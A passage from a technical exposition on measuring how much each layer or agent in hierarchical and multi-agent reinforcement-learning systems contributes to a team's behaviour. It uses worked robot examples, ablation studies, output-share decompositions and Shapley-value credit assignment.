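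TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical inputs to 1 for inputs that never overlap. An agent that never sends an empty message has p = 0, so deletion produces the largest possible shift.

The shift limits how far the expected reward can change:

|change in expected reward| ≤ osc(V) × TV,

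where osc(V) is the gap between the highest and lowest expected reward that can follow any input to the later agent. If the team earns between 0.6 and 0.7 whatever that agent reads, even the largest shift can change the reward by at most 0.1. Running more episodes makes the estimate of the change more precise but does not reduce the change itself.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of deleting one agent's message on 150 mathematics problems, using three agents in a chain: a Reasoner, an Actor and a Verifier. For each problem, they sampled four messages from the Reasoner, had the other two agents finish the problem four times from each message, and compared the average reward with the reward after deleting the message. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Replacing the message with a placeholder instead of deleting it made no detectable difference to the results.

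They looked most closely at the half of the problems where the final answer depended most on the Reasoner's message. In 52 of these, the four messages led to different average rewards, and deletion reduced the reward by 0.02 on average. The middle half of the reductions ranged from −0.08 to 0.19, so deletion helped on some problems and hurt on others. With so few runs per problem, some of this spread must be noise. In the other 23, all four messages led to the same reward, and deletion changed nothing in 22 of them. A maximal shift in the input therefore had little effect on the average reward. A walking controller may be less tolerant, since it learns from a narrow range of commands, while language models learn from very varied text.

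Chen and colleagues call the change in reward a bias because they want to know what a particular message was worth compared with others the agent might have sent. The same change is also the effect defined at the start of this section, with reward as the outcome, so it is an unbiased measure of whether the trained team depends on the component's presence. It would be a mistake to attribute all of it to lost information when part of it comes from confusing the other agents.

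Their own method avoids the shift by returning the team to the moment before a message, substituting another message sampled from the same agent, and letting the rest of the team finish. The value of message j is its average reward minus the average reward of the other messages sampled at that moment. This value is exact, apart from sampling noise, if the experimenter restores everything that affects what follows or resamples it from the right distribution. In a simulated robot team, that would include positions, velocities, any recurrent memory and the number of steps left on the current goal. Such a reset is hardly possible with physical robots.

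Substitutes from the component's own policy are also limited, because they cannot reveal the component's effect if the policy always makes the same choice. The trained high level in the two-door example always sends +0.1 to robot A, so every substitute would be +0.1 and the measured effect would be zero. A similar problem arose in the language-model teams. In a chain of two agents, rankings of the first agent's messages from two halves of the data agreed fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. In a chain of ten, the first agent only restated the problem, its alternative messages hardly differed in value, and the correlation was 0.01.

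### A relay that fell from 95 per cent to zero

Removing a component can disrupt robots far more than it disrupted the language models. *MAWAM* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a single network to control teams of up to four robot arms by imitating demonstrations. The network has no separate high-level policy, so it is useful here only as evidence about removal. It works on tokens, which are vectors that each represent a piece of the input or output. Some tokens represent the arms' actions, and others represent what each arm's camera will show over the next 1.2 seconds. Both kinds start as random noise. The network refines them together, and each arm's tokens can influence every other arm's.

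In the Long Pipeline Delivery task, four arms pass a shoe down a line. The intact network succeeded in 95 per cent of episodes, but success fell to 0 when Fan and colleagues deleted the future-view tokens at test time. This drop does not by itself show that each arm needs to foresee what its neighbours will do, because deletion removes the tokens as well as the prediction made from them. Fan and colleagues also ran a milder intervention, in which the tokens stayed in place as noise and the network never turned them into a prediction. The table shows success rates over 100 episodes per task.

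| Task | Arms | Intact | Future views left as noise | Future-view tokens deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift Barrier | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pass Shoe | 2 | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Place Food | 2 | 78% | 70% | not tested |
| Two Robots Stack Cube | 2 | 93% | 98% | 0% |
| Camera Alignment | 3 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Three Robots Stack Cube | 3 | 59% | 54% | 20% |
| Take Photo | 4 | 97% | 98% | 90% |
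| Long Pipeline Delivery | 4 | 95% | 98% | 0% |

With the tokens left as noise, the relay succeeded in 98 per cent of episodes, and no task's results changed by more than chance could explain. The arms can therefore coordinate without a finished picture of the future. Fan and colleagues conclude that the network uses the tokens as a shared space in which to compute the team's actions. But they point out that every training example contained these tokens, so deleting them gave the network an input layout it had never seen. The collapse could come from the loss of a needed workspace, from the unfamiliar layout, or from both. The network could still perform Lift Barrier and Camera Alignment after the deletion, so the unfamiliar layout does not disable it in general, though it might do so in tasks that demand more precise timing. Training a team without the tokens from the start would help to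 settle this, but Fan and colleagues do not report doing so.

They did train two other variants that help interpret the result. One kept the tokens but was not trained to predict future views during the team stage, and it still completed the relay in 91 per cent of episodes. The other had no exchange between the arms' tokens and completed only 39 per cent. For the relay, learning to exchange information between arms therefore mattered much more than learning to predict the team's future views. The 95-point drop after deletion is larger than one would expect from either retrained variant. However, the published standard errors cover only the choice of test episodes, not differences between seeds.

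The results were different for Place Food, in which one arm holds a lid while another handles meat. When the network was retrained without the training signal for future views, success fell from 78 to 47 per cent. Leaving the views as noise in the intact network at run time lowered it only to 70 per cent, a difference that could well be due to chance. Learning to predict future views apparently helped the arms learn the task, even though the trained arms can manage without completing the prediction. In this case, the retraining ablation and the run-time intervention lead to different conclusions about the same ability.

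Fan and colleagues also swapped the labels that tell each arm its role, and success in both Place Food and Camera Alignment fell to 0. Holding a lid and handling meat are not interchangeable jobs, as the two doors were, and each arm had done the same job from the same place in every Place Food demonstration. An arm with the wrong label was in an unfamiliar situation, so the result does not show whether it attempted the job on its new label or stopped acting coherently.

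Their most direct test of coordination disturbed an arm's movement rather than the network's internal parts. During the relay, they held one arm still for 16 control steps after it had released the shoe, and measured how much later the next arm began to move. The median delay was 12 steps in the full system and 6 in the variant without exchange between arms. The full system still succeeded in 99 per cent of these episodes, so the disturbance did not cause a general breakdown. The delay directly measures how one arm adjusts to another, and the difference between the variants links much of that adjustment to the exchange of information. The exchange does not account for all of the adjustment, since the arms in both variants also shared a camera view of the scene.

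### Switching a layer on

The interventions so far have removed an output or replaced it with a less suitable one. An experimenter can also insert an output associated with a particular behaviour and see whether the behaviour follows. Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, did both with a single simulated rat. Its network had a recurrent core, which learned to predict reward, followed by policy layers that produced the movements. Activity changed over one to ten seconds in the core and over less than a second in the policy layers, roughly as expected of a high and a low level.

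In one task, the rat had to touch a ball with a forepaw and touch it again 800 milliseconds later. One trained rat reached the ball by rearing and another by a spinning jump. Merel and colleagues picked the units whose activity changed most during these movements and held them at their average values. When they did this to 64 of the 128 units in the last policy layer, the jumping rat could no longer perform its jump. When they held a subset of core units fixed, it still jumped but sometimes missed the ball.

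The failed attempts suggest that the policy layers produce the jump and the core helps to aim it. The success rate alone suggests only that the policy layers are more important than the core. In a soccer team, it would likewise be useful to know whether an intervention stops the robots from passing or makes them pass to the wrong place.

The core may contribute as much as the policy layers, even though altering it had a weaker effect. The last policy layer feeds directly into the movements, while a disturbance in the core can fade before it reaches them. The policy layers also received sensory information that bypassed the core, and the unaltered core units may have compensated for the altered ones. When parts can replace each other, removing them one at a time underestimates their contributions, which is a reason to average over many combinations of removals.

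For the opposite experiment, Merel and colleagues recorded a layer's average activity while the rat spun around in search of a target, then inserted it into the same layer during the ball task. This sometimes made the rat spin, more reliably in layers closer to the movements, and the effect depended on the rat's posture at the time. Activating the core rarely produced a spin but occasionally produced dashes like those many of the trained rats made when searching a maze. These observations come from only two trained rats, and formal tests of such swaps would require more. Still, they show that inserting an output can reveal something that removing it cannot. If holding a layer fixed stops a movement, the movement may need that layer along with many others, but if activating the layer produces the movement, the layer's activity is enough to start it, given the state of the body and the rest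 of the network.

An experimenter could do the same with the soccer team by recording the high-level commands that two robots received during a pass and issuing them in another episode where the robots and the ball have similar positions. Commands from ordinary play would serve as a control, since robots close to a ball will sometimes pass it anyway. If passes followed much more often after the recorded pass commands than after the control commands, the pass commands would be enough to start a pass from such positions. Giving the pass commands to only one robot would show whether the other needs its own command or can respond to the ball without one.

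## Splitting each action into the shares of its layers

Replaying recorded commands requires running new episodes. If an old episode's log contains every layer's output, an engineer can instead split each recorded action into the parts that the layers supplied. The formula for this split is called an action decomposition, and it determines each layer's output share.

### How the layers' outputs combine

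For continuous actions such as velocities, the usual decomposition is a sum,

a = l + h,

where l is the low level's output and h the high level's. The robot that carries an object with a person adds its learned correction to the guiding command in this way.

If a robot chooses from a list of actions, each layer can give every action k a score. A function called the softmax turns the summed scores into probabilities:

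π(k) = exp(l_k + h_k) / Σ_j exp(l_j + h_j).

The choice of action depends only on the differences between the actions' scores, so a high level that adds 100 to every score has no effect on it. Anyone comparing the sizes of the layers' scores should therefore at least subtract each layer's mean over the actions first.

In a gated design, every module proposes a complete action and a gate computes the weight of each proposal:

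a = w h + (1 − w) l, with w between 0 and 1.

A gate can also mix probabilities, π(k) = w π_high(k) + (1 − w) π_low(k), which is equivalent to picking a module at random, the high level with probability w, and letting it choose the action. So w is the probability that the high level chooses, before the action is known. For example, w might be 0.1, with the high level going left with probability 0.9 and the low level with probability 0.1. If the robot goes left, the probability that the high level chose is 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 50 per cent.

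The soccer team's high level picks one skill from a menu, which is an extreme case of gating. The high level is the gate, and it gives the chosen skill a weight of 1 and the others 0. The formula has no term for the gate itself, so the high level's output share in that team is zero.

### Shares for the two robots

In the two-door example, robot A moves by a = (1, 0.1) at each step, with l = (1, 0) from the low level and h = (0, 0.1) from the high level. The simplest measure compares the lengths of the two vectors:

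‖h‖ / (‖l‖ + ‖h‖) = 0.1 / 1.1 ≈ 9%.

Another measure projects h onto the final action, to find how far h moves the robot in the direction in which it actually goes:

h·a / ‖a‖² = 0.01 / 1.01 ≈ 1%.

Robot B's shares are the same. Yet the high level produces all 4 units of separation, since the low level only moves both robots straight ahead. The high level's shares are small because most of each step is forward motion, which doesn't affect the separation. Its share of the sideways coordinate alone would be 100 per cent. We can use that coordinate here because we know it is the one that matters, but in a robot with dozens of joints, no single joint corresponds to staying out of a teammate's way.

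For discrete actions, one can compare the policy's probabilities with and without the component. Suppose each robot simply chooses left or right. The low level gives both a score of 0, and the high level adds 2 to robot A's score for left, which raises the probability of left from 50 to 88 per cent. The change in the log-probability of going left is log(0.88/0.50) = 0.57. If the robot happens to go right, the change for that action is −1.43. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages these changes over the actions that the full policy would choose:

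D_KL = Σ_k π(k) log [π(k) / π_without(k)] ≈ 0.88 × 0.57 − 0.12 × 1.43 ≈ 0.33.

It is zero if the component changes no probabilities and positive otherwise. Both measures apply to one decision at a time. Unlike a run-time intervention, they don't capture what the robot and its teammates would have done after the altered choice.

### Identical behaviour with different shares

Now suppose that the low level moves each robot forward by only 0.5 units per step and the high level supplies the other 0.5. Robot A's low level outputs (0.5, 0) and its high level outputs (0.5, 0.1), which still add up to (1, 0.1). The robots move exactly as before, but the high level's share is now about 50 per cent by either measure.

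The same manoeuvre works for any sum. For any function f of the state s,

a(s) = l(s) + h(s) = [l(s) + f(s)] + [h(s) − f(s)].

The two brackets are a new low level and a new high level, and the team's behaviour is unchanged. If we choose f(s) = c·a(s), the high level's projection share falls by c in every state. Since c can be any number, the same behaviour is compatible with any projection share, including negative shares and shares above 100 per cent.

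Scores and gate weights have the same problem. If 1 of the 2 points for left in the left-or-right example moves from the high level to the low level, robot A still goes left 88 per cent of the time, but the KL divergence falls from 0.33 to 0.07. With gate weights, mixing a high level that proposes (1, 1) at a weight of 10 per cent with a low level that proposes (1, 0) gives the same movement as a high level that proposes (1, 0.1) at a weight of 100 per cent.

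*Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for agents instead of layers. The method it studies estimates the value of a team's joint action as a sum of one value per agent, Q₁(x₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(xₙ, aₙ), where xᵢ is agent i's observation and aᵢ its action. The best fit determines each agent's value only up to an added term wᵢ(xᵢ), and these terms can take any values that sum to zero across the team. Every observation in this setting reveals the underlying state, so the terms can vary from state to state. A higher value therefore does not show that an agent matters more. However, wᵢ does not depend on the agent's action, so the difference in value between two actions of the same agent is well defined for the same observation.

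A trained team has only one low level and one high level, with definite outputs, and the other splits are hypothetical. The actual split matters a great deal to an engineer who wants to attach the high level to a different low level. But splits that produce the same behaviour earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour one over another. Two training runs could produce teams that act identically and have very different shares, so the share in one run is weak evidence about what the task requires of each layer.

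What can move from one layer to the other is also limited, because both layers must be able to compute f. If the low level receives neither the robot label nor the robot's position, it cannot take over any of the sideways motion. If it receives the position, it can take over from the second step onwards, since by then robot A is already on its own side.

Replacing a layer's output with its average partly avoids the problem. Let h̄ and f̄ be the averages of h and f over the states that the team visits. Before any motion moves between layers, the altered action is l(s) + h̄. Afterwards it is

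l(s) + f(s) + h̄ − f̄ = [l(s) + h̄] + [f(s) − f̄].

If f is constant, the last bracket is zero and the intervention gives the same result as before, but the result changes if f varies with the state. The table shows both cases, using a single average for both robots.

| Split | Low level of robot A | High level of robot A | High level's share by length | By projection | Separation with the high level at its average |
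|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 0.1) | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| Half the forward motion moved | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.1) | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Half the sideways motion moved | (1, 0.05) | (0, 0.05) | 5% | 0.5% | 2 |

The forward motion is the same for both robots at every step, so moving half of it to the low level doesn't change the effect of averaging the high level's output. The sideways motion depends on the robot label. If the low level supplies half of it, the robots stay 2 units apart when the high level's output is averaged, and the measured effect drops from 4 units to 2. Setting the high level's output to zero is more fragile, because even moving a constant amount of motion between levels changes the result. With half the forward motion moved, zeroing the high level would leave the robots 10 units short of the doors.

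### Ways of fixing the split

A constraint built into the network can make a split unique. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a single-agent network that estimates the value of each action as the sum of a value for the state and an advantage for the action. This split is not unique, because adding a constant to the state's value and subtracting it from every advantage leaves the sum unchanged. One remedy is to subtract the mean advantage over all actions, so that the advantages average zero. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) points out that the term called the state's value then equals the mean of the action values. The constraint selects one split by definition, so the meaning of each part depends on the constraint chosen.

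The choice can also be made during training. *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values* (2025) replaces the subtraction with a regularising term that favours the pair of values closest to zero. The same rule would work poorly for the two robots. If both layers could produce any movement, the pair of outputs that minimises ‖l‖² + ‖h‖² would split every action equally, so each layer would get 50 per cent for every task, whatever either had learned about coordination.

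A frozen base controller is a better anchor. In this design, called residual policy learning, engineers start from a controller that already works to some extent and train a network to add corrections to it. Since the base cannot change, training cannot move any function f into it. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Residual MPC*, did this with a single humanoid robot. Their base controller repeatedly plans a short stretch of movement from a physical model of the robot. The final torques τ at the joints are

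τ = τ_base + λ τ_correction,

with λ set to 0.1 in training.

Even then, one has to count everything added to the base controller's torques. Jeon and colleagues compared a network that adjusts the base controller's target joint positions with one that sets its own targets relative to a default posture. The two earned nearly the same reward. A zero output from the first network leaves the base torques unchanged, but a zero output from the second still pulls the robot towards the default posture. The network's raw output would therefore give different shares in the two designs. The difference between the final torque and the base torque is a safer measure because it includes this pull.

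With this base in place, Jeon and colleagues could see when the correction was most active. Its torques were larger, relative to the base controller's, at higher forward speeds and when the robot turned inwards while stepping sideways, which risks knocking its knees together. The planner has no rule against such collisions, and they suggest that the correction was making up for this. The difference in shares between situations is fairly informative here because they already knew what the base controller lacked.

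Training can also keep the correction as small as possible. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, trained an assistant that adds a correction a_r to the commands of a human pilot. The assistant doesn't know the pilot's goal and only has to meet general requirements such as not crashing. They point out that an assistant could meet a requirement to avoid collisions by cancelling every command and keeping the vehicle still. To prevent this, they minimise the average size of the correction while keeping the expected return J above a threshold d:

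minimise E‖a_r‖ subject to J > d.

If training succeeds, the corrections are no larger than needed to meet the requirements. For the two robots, this rule gives the original split. With the low level frozen at (1, 0), each robot needs at least 2 units of sideways correction over 20 steps, and any forward or backward correction would only add length. The high level's share by length is then 9 per cent. This figure is no longer arbitrary, but it is still a poor guide to how much the high level contributes to the separation.

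Training can also remove the split before deployment. *COLA* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a humanoid to carry objects with a person. It first trains a whole-body controller, then a correction to the controller's joint targets that uses the exact position and velocity of the carried object. Finally, it trains a single student network to imitate the sum of the targets and the correction, using only readings from the robot's own body. The student has no separate terms to compare. One could subtract the original controller's output from the student's and treat the remainder as a correction, but this would only show how the student differs from that controller, not that the student computes its action in two parts.

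### From outputs to movement

The sum of the layers' outputs is usually modified before it moves the robot. If actions must lie between −1 and 1, a base output of 0.9 and a correction of 0.5 add up to 1.4, which is clipped to 1. The correction is 36 per cent of the sum, but removing it would lower the action by only 0.1, while removing the base would lower it by 0.5. Either output alone could supply the remaining 0.4.

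A smooth squashing function has a similar effect. Tanh, for example, maps any number to between −1 and 1. If the other layer outputs 0, a correction of 1 raises the action from 0 to 0.76. If the other layer outputs 2, the same correction raises it only from 0.96 to 0.995. The low level in Guo and colleagues' method projects every action onto the safe ones, so it would also let some changes through and block others.

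Trumpp, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024), in *RaceMOP*, faced this problem in simulated car racing, where a learned correction helps a hand-designed planner to overtake. The cars are competitors, so the work bears on residual policies and not on teamwork. They note that common ways of bounding the action can bias it away from the planner's choice or, in the case of clipping, give the learning algorithm wrong gradients. They instead draw the action from a bell curve cut off at the limits, with its peak at the planner's action plus the scaled correction. When the correction is zero, the most likely action is the planner's, but the average action can differ. If the peak is at 0.9, the upper limit is 1 and the curve's standard deviation before the cut is 0.2, the limit, rather than either policy, lowers the average to about 0.80.

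Layers can also work against each other. Suppose one outputs a torque of 10 and the other −9, so that the net torque is 1. By length, the second layer's share is 47 per cent. By projection, the shares are 1,000 and −900 per cent, which add up to 100, but it would be odd to call either a fraction of the action. Jeon and colleagues therefore divided the size of the correction by the size of the base torque, not the net torque. They also calculated the cosine of the angle between the two torque vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposed. Around the moments when a foot was due to land or lift off, the correction almost completely opposed the base controller, which a measure of size alone would have missed.

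Small outputs can also add up over time while large ones cancel out. If the low level also makes each robot sway 0.5 units left and right on alternate steps, the high level's share by length is now 17 per cent at every step, even counting only sideways motion. After 20 steps, the sway has cancelled out and the high level's 0.1 units per step have added up to the full 2 units.

Adding up outputs over an episode would solve that problem but create another, because each layer's output depends on where earlier actions have taken the robot. Suppose the low level, instead of swaying, pulls each robot back towards the middle by 5 per cent of its sideways distance at every step. Robot A then finishes 1.28 units from the middle. The high level's outputs still add up to 2, or 156 per cent of that distance, while the low level's add up to −0.72. Switching off the high level would change the final position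 by only 1.28 units, because the low level would have nothing to pull back.

The same dependence can arise within a single action. In *REFINEPPO* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026), a method for single agents, the network starts from an action of zero and adds several corrections before the agent moves. It computes each correction from the state and the action built up so far. To see when each part of the action takes shape, Weerasekara and colleagues measured how far dimension j still is from its final value after correction k:

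e_{k,j} = average |final value − value after k| / average |final value|.

In a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand up, some dimensions of the action were close to their final values after one correction, while others changed much more later. The values of the dimensions that settled early also helped to predict later corrections to the others. An early correction may therefore matter more than its size suggests. Subtracting it from the total would not measure its full effect, because the later corrections would have been different without it. The same would be true of a team whose high level receives the low level's proposed action before correcting it.

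### A guided team compared with its unguided policy

So far the examples show that a small share can go with a large effect. Martinez, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models*, provide data on this from trained agents. The agents have flat policies and learn independently, so the study is evidence about the measure and not about layers. Each agent's base policy gives scores to five possible actions. A second branch, the guidance, corrects these scores using a world model, a network that has learned beforehand to predict the consequences of each action over the next few steps, including how teammates and opponents might respond. The guided policy is

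π(k) ∝ π_base(k) exp(α u_k),

where u_k is the correction for action k. The coefficient α starts at 0.1 and falls steadily to zero over the first 244 updates of training.

At every update, Martinez and colleagues calculated the KL divergence between the guided policy and the same policy without the correction. They used three tasks. In Tag, three predators chase a faster prey. In Spread, three agents cover three landmarks without colliding. In Adversary, two agents try to reach a target without revealing it to a third. The table shows averages over 30 seeds, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is an expert reference.

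| Task | Peak KL divergence | Best other method | Full method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 0.069 | 78.07 | 88.74 | 10.67 |
| Spread | 0.233 | 86.11 | 92.57 | 6.46 |
| Adversary | 0.141 | 105.48 | 105.81 | 0.33 |

The largest gain came in Tag, where the guidance changed the agents' choices least. The divergence there peaked at 0.069, which by a standard inequality means that the guidance shifted the probability of any given action by at most 19 percentage points on average. The limit for Spread is 34 points.

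Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern. The KL divergence also covers only the guidance, whereas the gain is for the full method, which includes a second world model that supplies the base policy with information throughout. The best competing method differs from task to task, though the gains keep the same order when all three are measured against an independent learner with a Transformer encoder (17.9, 12.9 and 2.9 points). In Adversary, the other methods already scored around 100, which may have left little room to improve.

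Timing probably matters more than any of this. The final scores come from the last 200 updates, long after the guidance has reached zero. In Tag and Spread, it was active for only about the first fifth of training. The guidance therefore has no share in the finished policy's output, and it must have affected the final score only by changing which actions the agents tried early in training. A few useful changes could help learning more than a larger number of less useful ones.

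Martinez and colleagues also checked whether the changes favoured better actions. For each action taken, they compared the change in its log-probability with an estimate of how much better than expected the action turned out. The average correlations were positive but small, at 0.036 in Tag, 0.058 in Spread and 0.038 in Adversary, so this measure does not single out Tag either. They acknowledge that the correlation is not evidence of a causal effect, and they rely on retraining without individual parts for that evidence. In one retrained variant, the guidance stayed on throughout training and so had a lasting share in the agents' choices. This variant performed worse than the version that phased the guidance out.

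## Dividing team performance among layers and agents

Output shares divide up a single action. An engineer may instead want to know how much of the team's result, such as its success rate or the distance between two robots, each component accounts for. The usual method is to run the trained team with various components removed and compare the results.

### Removing one component at a time

The simplest measure of this kind is the difference reward,

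Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ),

where G(z) is the performance of the whole team and G(z₋ᵢ) its performance without component i. Researchers first used it to train agents that share one reward. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, point out that any action of agent i that raises Dᵢ also raises the team's performance. This is because the second term leaves agent i out and so does not depend on what it does. For a trained team, the difference reward averaged over starting states is simply the effect of a run-time intervention on one component.

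In the two-door example, the team fails if we remove either the high level or the low level by setting its output to zero, so each layer has a difference reward of 1. These add up to 2, although the team's success is only worth 1. Difference rewards can also add up to too little. If either of two components could do a job alone, removing one changes nothing, so each has a difference reward of 0, even though the team would fail if both were removed.

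### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids both problems. Imagine assembling the team one component at a time and recording how much the outcome rises as each component goes in. The Shapley value of a component is its average rise over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)].

Here n is the number of components, the sum runs over every set C that does not contain component i, and v(C) is the outcome when only the components in C are in place. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of C come before i.

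As Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, explain, this is the only division that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the outcome of the full team minus the outcome with nothing in place.
- Symmetry: two components that always add the same amount receive the same value.
- Nullity: a component that never adds anything receives zero.
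- Linearity: if an outcome is a weighted sum of two others, so are the values. It follows that one can calculate values for each episode and average them.

They illustrate the result with a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can win a vote together, but none can win alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third. The small party has as much influence over votes as the large ones, just as a layer with a small output can matter as much as a layer with a large one.

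For the two robots, there are four sets of layers to try:

| Layers in place | Success | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Low level only | 0 | 0 |
| High level only | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 1 | 4 |

The two layers can be added in only two orders. Adding the second layer raises success from 0 to 1, whichever layer it is, so each layer receives ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. Adding the high level always raises separation by 4, and adding the low level never changes it, so the high level receives all 4 units and the low level none. Each division is right for its own outcome, but an engineer who wants to know what keeps the robots apart should use the division of separation, because the division of success also gives the low level credit for walking.

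A Shapley value of one half can be misleading on its own, because each layer receives it both when the team needs both layers and when either alone would be enough. In the second case, whichever layer is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing. Difference rewards distinguish these cases because they are 1 for each layer when the team needs both, and 0 for each when either would do. After running all the combinations, one can compute them without additional episodes, so it makes sense to report them alongside the Shapley values.

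### Layers within each robot

To find out which robot's layers matter, we can treat each robot's copy of a layer as a separate component. The two robots have four components, which gives 16 combinations. The team succeeds only with all four in place, so success rises only when the last one is added. Each component is last in a quarter of the possible orders, so it receives a quarter of the credit for success. Each high-level copy moves its own robot 2 units from the middle, whatever else is in place, so the high-level copies receive 2 units each for separation and the low-level copies receive nothing.

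In this case, adding up the credit for the copies gives the two layers the same totals as before, but this isn't always so. Suppose the doors are at (20, 0) and (20, −4). Robot A can walk straight ahead, and only robot B needs a command from its high level. Robot A's high-level copy now receives zero for both outcomes, and the other three components each receive one third of the success. The high level's total is one third and the low level's is two thirds, whereas treating each layer as a single component would still give each one half. The robots are the same in both calculations, so the low level gains credit only because we have counted it as two components that the team needs.

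The Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value, corrects for this by keeping the members of a group together in every order. If we group the copies by layer, the high level again receives one half, all of it for robot B's copy, and each low-level copy receives one quarter. Grouping by robot gives robot A's low level one half and each of robot B's two layers one quarter. An engineer still has to choose between layers and robots as the main units, but the result no longer depends on how many parts each unit has.

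### How the replacement changes the division

So far we have set missing outputs to zero. As with a single intervention, other replacement values give different results. The next table uses the original doors and treats each layer as one component.

| Low level replaced by | High level replaced by | Success: low, high | Separation: low, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | ½, ½ | 0, 4 |
| Its average | Zero | 0, 1 | 0, 4 |
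| Zero | A random side for each robot | ¾, ¼ | 0, 2 |
| Zero | Each robot's own average | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The high level's share of the success ranges from nothing to everything across the rows, although the trained team is the same in each row. In the third row, robots that walk forward with random sides succeed half of the time. The low level therefore contributes ½ when it is added first and 1 when it is added second, an average of ¾. The division of separation varies less, because the low level gets no credit in any row, but the total to be divided changes. Robots on random sides are already 2 units apart on average, so the high level is credited with only the remaining 2 units.

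Beechey and colleagues describe a similar case in their 2025 paper, but they divide performance among pieces of information rather than components. A vehicle comes to a junction where a sign shows the direction and distance of its destination. The correct turn scores 9 points and the wrong one −1, so a random turn scores 4 on average. If the vehicle would guess whenever the direction was hidden, the direction is worth 5 points and the distance nothing. If it could also work out the correct turn from the distance alone, each is worth 2.5 points. A vehicle that sees the whole sign behaves identically in both cases, so watching it drive normally can't show which division is correct.

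For general use, Beechey and colleagues fill in missing information by averaging the agent's action probabilities over the situations that fit what it can still see. They prove that this average is the closest match to the original policy in squared error. It also avoids the impossible combinations that arise when one fills in each missing feature independently. One could treat a missing high-level command the same way, averaging the low level's action probabilities over the commands the high level issues in similar situations. However, this average does not remove everything the high level contributes. For the two robots, it would restore the missing command, as in the last row of the table.

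### What the calculation costs

The number of combinations doubles with each added component. A team of three robots with two layers each has 6 components and 64 combinations. A team of ten such robots has 20 components and 1,048,576 combinations, and testing each combination in 100 episodes would take more than 100 million episodes.

Researchers therefore usually average over a random sample of orders. Each order requires about one combination per component, so 1,000 orders for the ten robots would require about 20,000 combinations. The estimate is unbiased, and its error depends on how much a component's contribution varies between orders. In the four-component example, a component adds 1 to success in a quarter of the orders and 0 in the rest, so the standard error would be 4 percentage points with 100 orders and 1.4 points with 1,000.

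In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the parts of single networks. The largest network was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight "experts", which are sub-networks that each process some of the input. They used 1,000 random orders to estimate Shapley values for all 256 experts on arithmetic, language identification and recalling capital cities. This took just under nine days on one processor.

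To test whether the ranking was useful, they removed experts according to their contribution to arithmetic and measured the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems, which had been about 65 per cent. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14 per cent. Removing a single top-ranked expert lowered it by about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. The ranking therefore carried over from sums with large numbers to word problems. This supports the order of the experts more than their exact values, since many sets of values would produce the same order.

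Dixit and colleagues also compared each neuron's contribution with the size of its connections in small networks that classify handwritten digits. The two were almost uncorrelated in networks with just enough neurons for the task and no penalty on large connections during training. The correlation was high when training did penalise large connections.

### Estimating contributions from single steps

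For large teams, Mahjoub and colleagues proposed a cheaper measure called Agent Importance. It averages difference rewards over the T steps of an evaluation:

importanceᵢ = (1/T) Σ (rₜ − rₜ₋ᵢ),

where rₜ is the team's reward at step t and rₜ₋ᵢ the reward it would have received if agent i had done nothing at that step. Before each step, they copy the simulator once for each agent, try out the altered step in the copy and then continue the episode with the original actions. The number of additional steps grows only in proportion to the number of agents. By comparison, calculating exact Shapley values for a single step took about two hours with 20 agents.

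They tested Agent Importance on flat teams in two simulated environments. In a foraging game, agents have different levels and can collect a food item only if the levels of the agents beside it add up to enough. In a warehouse, robots fetch and return shelves. Both simulators record each agent's individual reward, which the agents do not receive, so it provides an independent standard for comparison. With four agents and one learning algorithm, the pairwise correlations between Agent Importance, the Shapley value and the individual reward were at least 0.98 for each agent. Results for other algorithms followed the same trend. In a simplified version of the foraging game with agents of levels 1, 2 and 3, Agent Importance also ranked the agents in the expected order.

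Each of these correlations is for a single agent, and may be partly due to every measure rising as a team learns. Ranking the agents against each other is a stricter test. In these rankings, the Shapley value agreed with the individual rewards somewhat more consistently than Agent Importance did, though Agent Importance seldom gave a different order.

A more serious limitation is that both measures captured effects only one step ahead. Suppose we apply Agent Importance to the layers of the two robots, with doors 1 unit wide and a reward of 1 on the last step if the robots reach different doors. Without the low level's last output, the robots stop short of the doors and lose the reward, so the low level's importance is 1/20. Without the high level's last output, they finish 1.9 units from the middle instead of 2 and still pass through the doors, so the high level's importance is zero, although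 it kept the robots apart throughout the episode. Such measures are particularly likely to underestimate a layer that sets goals well before they produce any reward. The published checks do not rule out this problem because the exact Shapley values had the same short horizon.

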